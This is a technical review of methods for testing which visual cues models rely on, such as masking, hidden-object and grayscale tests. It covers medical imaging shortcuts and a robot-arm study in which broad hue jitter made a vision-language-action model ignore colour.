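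The table distinguishes ignoring colour from the other two explanations, but not redundancy from inference. Telling those two apart requires a task in which the model must report the colour itself. If a model names the usual colours of objects in gray pictures, and brightness doesn't reveal them, it must be inferring them. When the task is only to recognise the object, the distinction is hard to test and matters much less.

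### The same problem in language research

Language researchers have a similar test called a partial-input baseline. In natural language inference, a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To look for shortcuts in a dataset, researchers train a new model on the hypotheses alone. If it does well, the hypotheses contain patterns that predict the answer without the premise.

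If a model given only part of the input does badly, the dataset may still contain shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this with an artificial dataset in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. A with B meant "implies", A with F meant "contradicts" and A with D meant "neither", and the other combinations followed the same pattern. A single code word gave no information about the answer, so a model that saw only one of the sentences could do no better than chance from the codes. A model that saw both could get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

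Feng and colleagues then looked for such shortcuts in SNLI, a widely used dataset. A model trained on the hypotheses alone scored 70.10%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. In one of these examples, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradicts", probably because children in the dataset who face a camera are usually smiling.

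The equivalent mistake in vision would be to conclude that a dataset has no background shortcut because a classifier trained on backgrounds alone scores at chance. The background might still predict the label in combination with the object's colour.

A high score from a partial-input baseline can also mislead. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested models trained on both the premise and the hypothesis. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. In one example, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", and they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer as before and be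 wrong.

One study edited the premises of 600 language-inference examples, half of them from SNLI, so that the correct answer changed. On the SNLI half, the models' accuracy was 76% to 90% for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when the answer changed from "neither" to "implies". The models were therefore using the premise most of the time, even though they could often have answered without it. Similarly, if a classifier retrained on gray photographs does well, that doesn't show that the original classifier ignores colour.

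### Removing a cue inside the network

The subtitle of Wang and Lu's *Inference Dynamics*, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", refers to removing cues inside the network, not from the photograph. Wang and Lu only studied cases where removing the cue from the input had worked, lowering the raw score of the predicted category by at least 0.5.

For each case, they ran the classifier on the original image and on a copy without the cue. They then went back to the original run and, at one layer, replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the run without the cue. The rest of the network continued from there. They repeated this separately for each layer l and calculated

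W_l = [ z_c(x) − z_c(after replacement at l) ] / [ z_c(x) − z_c(x without q) ]

The denominator, Δ, is how much the predicted category's score drops when the cue q is removed from the image x. Suppose the score is 10 with the cue and 6 without it, so Δ is 4. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 6.4, W is 3.6 / 4, or 0.9, so the replacement has undone most of the cue's effect. If replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 9.6, W is 0.1.

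Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on two datasets with known shortcuts. In 86% to 93% of cases, W fell to 0.2 or below and stayed there for at least three consecutive tested layers. The median starting point for these low values was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, information from the cue had usually spread to other locations, which the replacement left untouched. Wang and Lu call this "lock-in". They claim only that changing the activations at the cue's original location no longer removes its effect, not that the effect is irreversible.

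Part of the transformer's result may follow from the design. Vision transformers usually compute their final output from a separate summary token, which Wang and Lu never replaced. In such a network, replacing the image tokens after the last layer can't change the output. This can't explain the results for the ResNet-50, which has no such token.

The experiment shows that internal ablations can mislead, because a model may still have used a cue even if replacing the cue's activations late in the network doesn't change the answer. This doesn't make input ablation less reliable, because removing the cue from the image keeps its information out of the network, provided no trace of it remains elsewhere in the image.

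## What does it mean when a model succeeds with the object itself hidden?

Most of the tests so far removed one cue and measured how much worse the model did. A hidden-object test removes everything that should matter for the task and checks whether the model still beats chance. If a classifier can detect skin cancer in photographs with the mole blacked out, something else in the photographs must predict the answer. A blind test goes to the extreme and withholds the whole image from a VLM.

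As with other ablation tests, the meaning of a success depends on whether the researchers also hid the object during training. If they did, success shows only that the images contain a usable pattern outside the object. If they hid it only in testing, success shows that a model trained on intact images can use the rest of the image.

Most of the medical studies below report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, however rare the disease is, and a perfect model gets 1.

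### Skin lesions and COVID-19

An early example is the work of Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*. They trained networks to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, using 872 images from a teaching atlas and 2,594 from the ISIC Archive, a public collection. They hid the lesion in three steps, and trained new networks at each one:

1. They painted the lesion black but kept its outline.
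2. They covered it with a black rectangle, which also hid the outline.
3. They enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299-pixel image, which hid about 70% of the picture and usually the lesion's size.

The AUC fell as more of the image was hidden, but it was still well above chance after the last step. Networks trained and tested on completely black images scored 0.5, which is chance level, as expected.

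The networks also beat the 0.67 that dermatologists scored on a separate benchmark, but this comparison is unfair because the dermatologists judged different images and had no chance to learn a dataset's quirks. The last step also leaked some information about lesion size, since a lesion too big for the standard rectangle got a bigger rectangle.

Networks trained on the archive and tested on the atlas still beat chance, so the pattern wasn't limited to one collection. Bissoto and colleagues suspected traces of how people took the photographs, such as ink marks, rulers and gel bubbles, but did not identify the cause. The surrounding skin might also hold real medical information, though they thought this unlikely.

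Because they retrained the networks, the experiment doesn't show that a network trained on intact photographs ignores the lesion. But two other results suggest that networks learn little about lesions from these datasets. Networks given only maps of the structures dermatologists look for did worse than networks given only the surrounding skin. In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues, 2020), a network trained with masks that preserved the lesion's shape did no better than networks trained without any clinically meaningful information.

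A more direct way to test a suspected shortcut is to add it to an image. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes an experiment that adds four purple dots, similar to a dermatologist's ink marks, to synthetic skin images and measures the change in the predicted probability of cancer.

In early COVID-19 research, the likely shortcut was the source of the images. Most studies took their COVID-19 X-rays from one public repository and the rest from elsewhere. One study reported 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 images and 50 healthy ones, but the healthy ones came from a collection of children's X-rays, so a network could have scored well by telling children from adults.

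In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) hid most of the lungs in X-rays from four datasets by painting a large black square over the centre. They then trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to identify which dataset each image came from. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of datasets. Evening out the contrast and trimming the images to remove two obvious clues hardly changed this result.

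They also trained networks to detect COVID-19 and took the test images without COVID-19 from a dataset not used in training. The AUC was 0.62 to 0.68 for two of the datasets. It fell below chance, to about 0.4, for the children's X-rays, probably because the network tended to label unfamiliar X-rays as COVID-19.

This doesn't prove that the published classifiers recognised the source instead of the disease. But since they could have, their high scores were poor evidence that they detected COVID-19.

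Cropping the X-rays to the lungs would not solve the problem. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that a ResNet50 trained on images showing only the heart and lung tissue still identified the source dataset 98.96% of the time.

### Photographs with only the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, compared retrained and ordinary networks on the same hidden-object images. They grouped 370 ImageNet categories into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and kept photographs that had exactly one labelled box around an object. The result, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per group. They then made several altered versions:

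- **Background only:** a black rectangle or a repeated strip of the background covers the object's box. A third version blacks out the object along its outline, so its shape remains.
- **Object only:** the object stays and the background turns black.
- **Mixed:** the object appears on a background from the same group, a random group or the next group on the list.

They avoided inpainting, in case the generator painted clues to the category back in.

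The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50s on the test images with a repeated strip covering the object. Random guessing among the nine groups would score 11.1%.

| Training images | Accuracy with the object hidden |
|---|---|
| Backgrounds only, filled the same way | 50.3% |
| Ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs | 40.5% |
| A larger set of photographs from the same nine groups | 43.6% |
| All of ImageNet | 17.8% |
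| Objects on random backgrounds | 14.6% |

The 50.3% from retraining shows that backgrounds contain a lot of information about the object. Networks trained on ordinary photographs of the nine groups had learned to use much of it, even though the objects were visible in training. But the network trained on all of ImageNet scored only 17.8%, so the 50.3% would badly overstate how well that network can classify backgrounds.

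Xiao and colleagues varied the number of categories and the amount of training data, but neither explained much of this gap. The scoring may explain part of it. A network trained on all of ImageNet chooses among 1,000 categories, 630 of them outside the nine groups. If choosing one of those 630 counted as wrong, random guessing would score only about 4%.

The filled rectangle also shows the object's approximate size. A network trained on images with the background blacked out still scored about 23% on the background-only images.

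Xiao and colleagues tested whether networks use the background when the object is visible by comparing accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same group with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Both kinds of image have cut-and-paste artefacts, so the difference in accuracy comes mostly from the background. With random backgrounds, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 76.3% for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and from 89.9% to 75.6% for the one trained on the larger nine-group set. Adversarial training did not shrink this gap.

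Newer networks trained on ImageNet can also classify some images from the background alone. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used inpainting with human supervision to remove the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, and tested 35 existing models without retraining them. Six representative models predicted the missing object's exact category 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 categories most similar to the right one. Inpainting may have left a few hints about the objects, but the models clearly associate backgrounds with particular objects.

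The same models lost about 12 to 16 points on images of the object against a plain background, so they still relied mostly on the object.

### Confident answers from a few pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) hid most of each image, regardless of where the object was. They call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a category in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

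The CIFAR-10 test started with the whole picture and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels remained, or about 51 out of 1,024. A ResNet20 trained on normal images scored 92.5% on both the full pictures and these few pixels. It scored 10%, which is chance, on a random 5% of the pixels. Four people who looked at the selected pixels averaged 19.2%.

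On ImageNet, a faster version of the search found that a network needed only 9% of the image on average to be at least 90% confident. These pixels often lay near the borders. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo.

These results come from networks trained on full images, but they don't show that the networks normally rely on those pixels. The search tailors the mask to one network and one picture, so it may find combinations of pixels and blank space that happen to work. One ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy on pixels chosen for it, but another ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights reached 25.8% on the same pixels.

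Carter and colleagues therefore also trained new networks on the selected pixels. These networks scored 92.5% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with 10% of the pixels, they scored 71.4%, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on full images. The team concluded that the pixels carry real statistical patterns that hold across the dataset.

The weakness in this conclusion is that the search uses the full picture and the original network's answer to decide which pixels to keep. The positions of the kept pixels can therefore reveal the answer, whatever their colours, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* found with other masks on CIFAR-10. The new networks may have learned partly from these positions.

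Choosing the pixels at random avoids this leak. New networks trained and tested on a random 5% of the pixels scored about 50%, so even this small sample holds a lot of information. Some of it is probably colour, such as the blue of the sky behind an aeroplane.

### An audit of chest X-rays and retinal photographs

*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) combined retraining, testing without retraining, data from other hospitals and a human reader. It used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, and covered five conditions: pneumonia, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, air around the lungs (pneumothorax) and partly collapsed lung tissue.

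They made five versions of every image. One was intact, two hid the lungs and two showed only the lungs. In each pair, one mask followed the outline of the lungs and the other was a rectangle. They trained a separate set of convolutional networks on each version and tested every set on all five.

Networks trained and tested with a rectangle over the lungs did well on every condition, with their lowest AUC, 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex, and the direction of the X-ray, scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks used information beyond those three facts.

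For all five conditions, the networks trained on intact X-rays did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. This is stronger evidence that ordinary networks use the surroundings, but some of what lies outside the lungs is medically relevant. A mask that follows the lungs leaves the heart visible, and fluid can collect just outside the outline. Cut-out lungs on a black background also look unlike the training images, which may have lowered the scores with only the lungs visible.

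A radiology resident tried to diagnose a sample of the images. The images with the lungs hidden contained 35 cases of the conditions, and the resident identified two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. The resident also struggled with many intact images without other information about the patient, so the hidden lungs were not the only problem.

On about 22,000 intact X-rays from an American dataset, the networks trained with the rectangle scored 0.52 to 0.58, while those trained on intact images scored 0.56 to 0.72. Sourget and colleagues had expected this because shortcuts are often specific to one dataset. But the rectangle had hidden the lungs in every training image, which may also have lowered those networks' scores.

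The type of X-ray machine may explain part of the remaining signal. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists the PadChest images by manufacturer. In the paper's selection, about 90% of the pneumothorax cases came from Philips machines, compared with about half of the other images. A model given only the manufacturer would get an AUC of about 0.70 for pneumothorax.

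Sourget and colleagues ran the same test on 1,345 photographs of the retina. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise partly by how much of the optic disc is taken up by a hollow called the cup. With a rectangle over the disc, the AUC was 0.44, about what you'd expect from a network with no shortcut. With only the disc visible, it was 0.78.

But the networks still seemed to use a shortcut inside the disc. When the team slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only the glaucoma images, the AUC of the networks trained on discs rose to 1.0. These networks apparently treated a large disc as a sign of glaucoma, although disc size alone does not indicate the disease and varies between populations. A test that hides the object can't detect this kind of shortcut, because it hides the shortcut too.

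A test on brain scans gave a clearer negative result. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), a network predicted the average brightness of the left pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, after a correction meant to remove correlations with other regions. The network's predictions explained 74% of the variation on full scans and essentially none when the pallidum was masked.

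### When is the surviving information a shortcut?

A pattern that people can't see may still be real rather than an artefact. Radiologists can't identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, but Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained networks that did so with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks still identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, so they had not just learned patterns specific to one hospital.

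There was no obvious object to hide, so the team removed possible cues one at a time and trained new networks on the results:

- Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.94 to 0.96.
- Blacking out any one of nine equal squares left the AUC for white patients at 0.90 or 0.91. A single square on its own gave 0.60 to 0.88.
- High-pass filtering left performance high even when radiologists could not tell that the image was an X-ray.
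- Shrinking the X-rays to 4 × 4 pixels still gave 0.63 to 0.66.

These results show that the information is spread widely through the images, but they do not show which parts the original networks used. To investigate this, the team took a network trained on intact X-rays and tested it on masked ones without retraining it. Its AUC was 0.93 to 0.94 on intact images, 0.85 to 0.87 with the lungs hidden and 0.68 to 0.74 with only the lungs visible. The network could therefore use information outside the lungs, though some of the drop in AUC may be due to the unfamiliar masks.

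Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and lists of diagnoses reached at most 0.61. The team could not find the cause.

*SHORTKIT-ML* defines shortcuts as signals that are irrelevant to the task, don't cause the outcome, and predict it in the training data but become unreliable elsewhere. A signal can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, the race signal stays reliable across hospitals, but a diagnostic model that used it could still treat some patients unfairly.

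Chest drains are another example. Doctors use them to treat pneumothorax, so a drain may predict the condition in any hospital. But a model that relies on drains mostly finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier network that scored 0.94 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without. Testing only on patients without drains would expose this problem, which testing at another hospital could miss.

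It is harder to judge whether a model should rely on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use them, especially when an object is blurry. A wildlife classifier could reasonably use water as evidence for a duck if it will only be given images of ducks in their usual habitat, but this becomes a problem if it also has to recognise ducks on a road.

For a medical model, it is useful to check whether the surviving signal is available before diagnosis and still helps among patients scanned on the same machine. If so, it might be a real sign of disease that doctors haven't noticed, but that wouldn't settle whether a model should use it. Banerjee and colleagues found that a network trained to detect disease also contained information about race, which a new final layer could recover with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. This doesn't prove that the network used race in its diagnoses. If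 it did, and misdiagnosed Black patients as a result, radiologists looking at the same X-rays would have no way to tell. The team therefore recommends comparing a model's performance across racial groups, which can reveal the harm even if nobody finds the cue.

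## How did a grayscale test help expose a robot model that had lost colour?

In a study first released in July 2026, Watanabe and colleagues tested how easily coloured light could make a robot fail, and whether training on recoloured images would prevent it. The training worked, but the robot could no longer choose correctly between a red ball and a blue one, and the robustness tests did not reveal the problem.

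### A defence that passed its tests

The team trained SmolVLA, a small open VLA, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated table-top tasks for a robot arm. They tested it on three groups of tasks, with 500 attempts per group. The layout varies in LIBERO-Spatial, the object to pick up varies in LIBERO-Object, and the tasks in LIBERO-10 are longer.

The researchers then added a spotlight to the simulated scene. An automatic search adjusted the light's colour, brightness and position to find a fixed setting that made the arm fail and stray far from its normal path. The search worked without access to the model's internals, and the robot, cameras and objects stayed the same.

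The defence was the broad colour jitter described earlier. It randomly shifted hue and saturation, varied brightness widely, and changed contrast and sharpness a little. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Undefended, normal light | Undefended, spotlight | Defended, normal light | Defended, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 83.0 | 0 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4 | 0 | 89.8 | 93.2 |
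| LIBERO-10 | 58.4 | 0 | 50.2 | 47.2 |

The undefended model failed every time under the spotlight, and even randomly chosen spotlights cut its success rate to between 8% and 22%. The defended model did about as well with the spotlight as without it, though the defence lowered its success rate in normal light by 4 points on LIBERO-Spatial and 8 on LIBERO-10. On these results alone, the defence would probably have been considered a success.

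### The grayscale result

The team next converted the camera images to grayscale and ran both models again without retraining them.

| Tasks | Undefended, colour | Undefended, gray | Defended, colour | Defended, gray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2 | 0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4 | 10 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4 | 0 | 50.2 | 47.8 |

The defended model kept 101%, 101% and 95% of its success without colour. These scores were a warning, even though they would be excellent in a robustness benchmark. The team had just trained the model on images with random hues, and it seemed to have become robust to coloured light by no longer using colour.

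LIBERO can't reveal a loss of colour, because its tasks rarely involve objects that differ only in colour. The defended model's grayscale results confirm that most of the tasks can be done without it, so the test couldn't show whether the model ignored colour or just didn't need it here. To find out, the team needed a task that depends on colour.

### Two balls of the same shape

The experiment used a real robot arm with one camera in front of it and another on its wrist. The researchers fine-tuned SmolVLA on 240 demonstrations in which a person guided the arm to a red or a blue ball. The balls had the same shape and appeared in every combination of four starting positions, and the instruction named the colour to pick up.

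In normal light, the undefended model succeeded in 63 of 80 trials (78.8%) and the defended model in 39 of 80 (48.8%).

| | Success | Grasped the wrong ball | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| Defended | 39 | 37 | 4 |

Grasping the wrong-coloured ball accounted for 90.2% of the defended model's failures. The model handled the balls better than the undefended one, with 4 failures of other kinds against 15. But it chose the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, so its choice of ball had become random. Judged by success rates alone, it would seem to have lost only part of its ability.

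A simpler task showed that the defended model had no general problem with balls. When the robot only had to put a single red ball into a black bin, the defended model succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 70% for the undefended model. Under a real spotlight, the defended model succeeded 70% of the time and the undefended model never did.

The team repeated the experiment with pi-0.5, a larger VLA. Its success in the two-ball task fell from 47.5% without the defence to 40.0% with it. A two-proportion test estimates whether a gap like this could easily arise by chance:

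z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of trials, and p is the success rate of both groups combined. If the models were equally good, z would be above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty.

| Model | Undefended | Defended | p | Square root | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 63 of 80 | 39 of 80 | 0.638 | 0.076 | 0.300 / 0.076 ≈ 3.9 |
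| pi-0.5 | 38 of 80 | 32 of 80 | 0.438 | 0.078 | 0.075 / 0.078 ≈ 1.0 |

Chance would produce a gap as large as SmolVLA's less than once in 10,000 comparisons, but a gap as large as pi-0.5's about one time in three. Even before any defence, pi-0.5 had little ability to choose the right ball, so the defence had little to remove. It succeeded 38 times and grasped the wrong ball 35 times, which the team attribute to its original training. Its results therefore neither support nor contradict the claim that the defence removes colour, so the only evidence for that claim comes from SmolVLA.

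The z of 3.9 accounts for chance variation in the trials, but it compares only one defended copy of the model with one undefended copy. Two copies trained in the same way can behave differently, so chance variation in training could still explain the difference.

### A repair that leaves hue alone

An example shows why random hues would have this effect. Suppose that in a demonstration the arm reaches for the red ball after the instruction to pick up the red one. The jitter shifts every hue by 120 degrees, so the red ball becomes green and the blue ball becomes red. The instruction is still to pick up the red ball, but the demonstrated movement now goes to the green one. Over many such images, the word "red" stops predicting the colour of the correct ball. A model could in principle learn to detect that the whole scene had changed colour and correct for it, but this one evidently didn't.

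The team's alternative, ChromaGuard, varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness over the same ranges but never changes hue. With this training, SmolVLA succeeded in 95.0% of 80 trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. In normal light it never grasped the wrong ball. Its success rate also beat the undefended model's 78.8%, so the other variations seem to have made it better at the task in general.

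The two defences differ only in whether they change hue, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence about the cause. They scored 39 and 76 out of 80, a difference with a z-score of about 6.5.

Several variants of ChromaGuard also make an accident of training a less likely explanation. In most variants the team held one more property constant, and in one they used narrower ranges. They ran 40 trials per condition for each variant and 80 for the full version.

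| Version | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Full ChromaGuard | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| Saturation also constant | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Contrast also constant | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Sharpness also constant | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| Brightness also constant | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Narrower ranges | 82.5% | 45.0% |

These six models failed 32 times in total in normal light, and none of the failures involved grasping an object of the wrong colour. That would be very unlikely if the loss of colour were unrelated to the broad hue changes.

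The variants also suggest which changes protect against the spotlight. Varying saturation appears to add almost nothing, since 87.5% and 88.8% are indistinguishable with this many trials. Wide ranges and varying brightness both matter a lot. Much of the harm from the spotlight may come from changes in brightness, which might explain how ChromaGuard copes with coloured light despite never training on shifted hues.

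The team ran 40 trials per model to test whether ChromaGuard makes it harder to distinguish colours of similar hue, such as red and pink, which differ mainly in saturation and brightness. ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of trials, the undefended model in 65.0% and the model with broad jitter in 50.0%, though the gap between the last two is too small to be sure of (z ≈ 1.4). Changing the saturation of a whole image usually leaves the red object more saturated than the pink one, so the model can still compare them. Under the spotlight, ChromaGuard's success rate fell to 72.5%, and in all 11 failures the robot grasped the wrong object.

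### Gaps between the grayscale test and the ball test

The grayscale test used models trained in simulation, while the ball-picking test used models fine-tuned on real demonstrations. The team didn't report a grayscale test of the ball-picking models, or give the simulation-trained models a task that depended on colour. It is therefore reasonable to link high grayscale success to random choices of ball, but the evidence is indirect because the link depends on the two defended models having had the same kind of jitter.

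There is also no grayscale result for ChromaGuard, which may be the most important gap. ChromaGuard's training multiplies saturation by a factor between 0 and 4. If all values were equally likely, about one image in 40 had less than a tenth of its colour left. A model trained this way might do very well on gray images in LIBERO but still use colour when it was available. The harmful defence and the good one would then both pass the grayscale test, and only the ball task would distinguish them.

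The undefended model may have collapsed partly because the input was unfamiliar. The number of attempts behind the gray results is unclear, but it can't have been 500 throughout, because no whole number of successes out of 500 gives 80.1% or 90.5%.

The team say the defence turned the visual encoder into a grayscale processor. In SmolVLA, the damage is probably in the later parts of the model, because the team trained only those and froze the encoder. The encoder therefore gives the same output for a given image before and after the defence. Colour information probably still reaches the later parts, which have learned not to use it. Examining the encoder alone would reveal no fault, and retraining the later parts might be enough to repair the model.

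The team also deliberately widened the hue jitter to its limit. By default, the training software shifts hue by at most 18 degrees, which leaves red and blue far apart. They didn't test any ranges in between, so nobody knows how much hue variation it takes to do harm. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA called GR00T with a hue setting of 0.08, which is about 29 degrees if it means a fraction of the colour wheel. Some developers, though, want their models to rely less on colour. *RoboBERT* (2025) describes colour jitter as a way to achieve this, on the grounds that edges, shapes and textures matter more for the robot's tasks. That may be sensible for a robot that never has to pick things by colour.

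### Changing what other robots see

No independent group seems to have repeated the ball experiment. The closest study is *RawVLA*, in which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined camera processing by shifting the white balance, hue and saturation of images in LIBERO. Pi-0.5 and related models performed comparatively well, which the team attribute to visual augmentation during training. Given how LIBERO works, this result is ambiguous in the same way as the grayscale one. Pi-0.5 may have kept succeeding because it already made little use of colour, which would fit its near-random choices between the balls. This is only a guess, because the two groups used differently trained copies of the model.

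A very similar failure occurs with language. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that rewording the instructions did surprisingly little harm to many VLAs. When they deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on LIBERO-Object. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the robots often went for the original object. The models withstood rewording largely because they ignored the instructions, just as the defended SmolVLA withstood coloured light because it ignored colour.

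Fei and colleagues also used blank images to explain why some models withstood changes in lighting. With every camera black, success was close to zero. With only the outside camera black, three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time, so the wrist camera alone was often enough. The team says that lighting changes affect the close-up wrist view less. Altered lighting lowered success by 11 points for a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera and by 27 points for a version without one, which supports this explanation.

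A black frame is itself an unusual input, and Suh and colleagues measured how much that matters. Blacking out pi-0.5's outside camera left it with 22.7% success in LIBERO-Spatial. When they replaced the model's internal representation of the black frame with the average representation of normal training images, success rose to 64.7%, even though the average contains no information about the current scene. Training with black frames raised success to about 95%. So much of the original drop came from the black frame rather than the missing view, although the average may have helped by indicating where objects usually are. The same replacement made GR00T perform worse.

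Success rates also did not reflect a side effect of this repair. When the average replaced the black frame, pi-0.5 disturbed other objects in 13.3% of attempts, up from 6.7%.

In simulation, Suh and colleagues removed objects from one camera's view by setting the simulator not to draw them for that camera. The objects were still physically present, but the camera showed the background behind them, which avoids both the fill and the outline of a mask. Removing the objects from the outside view cut success from about 95% to between 36% and 57%, while removing them from the wrist view cut it to 2.7% or less. The outside camera still showed the objects in the second case, but the models could make little use of it. On a real arm, pi-0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with the outside camera black and in none with the wrist camera black.

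With ordinary masks, the choice of fill colour can reverse the conclusion. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, masked the robot's gripper in the images given to pi-0.5 in LIBERO-Object, where the model normally succeeded 95.6% of the time. Success was 97.4% when the gripper was painted black, but only 3.2% when it was painted the colour of the background. The model can still locate a black gripper, but not one that blends into the background. Someone who had tried only the black fill would have concluded that pi-0.5 didn't rely on seeing its gripper.

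*Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports that a VLA given no images could still do many of the simpler LIBERO tasks using its arm's position and the task context, though it did much worse on longer tasks. The objects in LIBERO-Object sit in fixed layouts, so a model can often reach the right place by repeating movements it learned in training. A high success rate there is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its cameras well, let alone that it uses colour.

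The point is even clearer in simulated driving. de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, asked general-purpose VLMs to choose actions such as "slow" or "left" from a picture of the road. For comparison, they first ran simple controllers. One that always chose "slow" crashed in 3.1% of runs, while one that followed hand-written rules and knew the exact positions of the other cars crashed in 37.5%. A VLM that always chose "slow" would therefore seem to drive well even if it ignored the picture.

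To find out whether the VLMs used the picture of the road, the team replaced it with plain gray, random noise or a different road. As a control, they also sent the same picture twice. Kimi-K3 changed its answer 77% of the time when a gray image replaced the road, but it also changed its answer 79% of the time when it got the identical picture again, so the gray-image result is not evidence that it relied on the picture.

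Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, did use the picture. It stopped when the car ahead was close and chose other actions when the road was clearer. But when the team flipped the road left to right, none of its 50 "left" decisions became "right". The model got information about distance from the image but apparently none about direction, a difference that blanking the image could not have revealed.

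## Which cues do other robustness defences weaken or strengthen?

Broad colour jitter seems to have taught the robot model of Watanabe and colleagues to ignore colour. Adversarial training, by contrast, often makes image classifiers depend more on colour and on backgrounds. The usual form of adversarial training changes every pixel of a training image very slightly, in whatever way most increases the classifier's error.

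### Adversarial training and colour

Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks on images in which every pixel had been given the image's average colour, leaving only the overall tint. On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, an ordinary ResNet18 got 8.0% of these images right and three adversarially trained ones got 15.6% to 17.6%. On ImageNet, where guessing scores 0.1%, a ResNet50 scored 0.26% without adversarial training and up to 0.43% with it. The adversarially trained networks could therefore get more from the tint alone, but this doesn't show how much they use it in intact images.

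In the other test, which was closer to normal use, the team drew a red, green, blue or white border around each photograph. A border 5 pixels wide covers less than 9% of an ImageNet picture and hides little of the object, but it lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks more than twice as much as that of ordinary ones. The drop for adversarially trained networks also varied more with the border's colour. This suggests that the colour itself caused some of the drop, since the border's hard edges were always in the same place.

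Carletti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reduces a network's effective capacity, so it relies on simple cues. They found many internal features that nearly duplicated each other. But the networks' features also contained information that the final layer didn't use. Retraining only the final layer of one CIFAR-10 network on normal images raised its accuracy from 64.4% to 72.2% and lowered its accuracy under attack from 33.4% to 20.4%.

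*The Shape of Events* gives grayscale results for several defences, all with the same ResNet-34 design and all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

| Training | Colour (%) | Grayscale (%) | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 62.4 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial | 66.0 | 49.5 | 0.75 |
| With random noise | 74.4 | 63.3 | 0.85 |
| With added images repainted in other styles | 72.2 | 62.5 | 0.87 |
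| Distilled from a grayscale network | 74.6 | 69.5 | 0.93 |
| Distilled from event-camera data | 69.7 | 64.6 | 0.93 |

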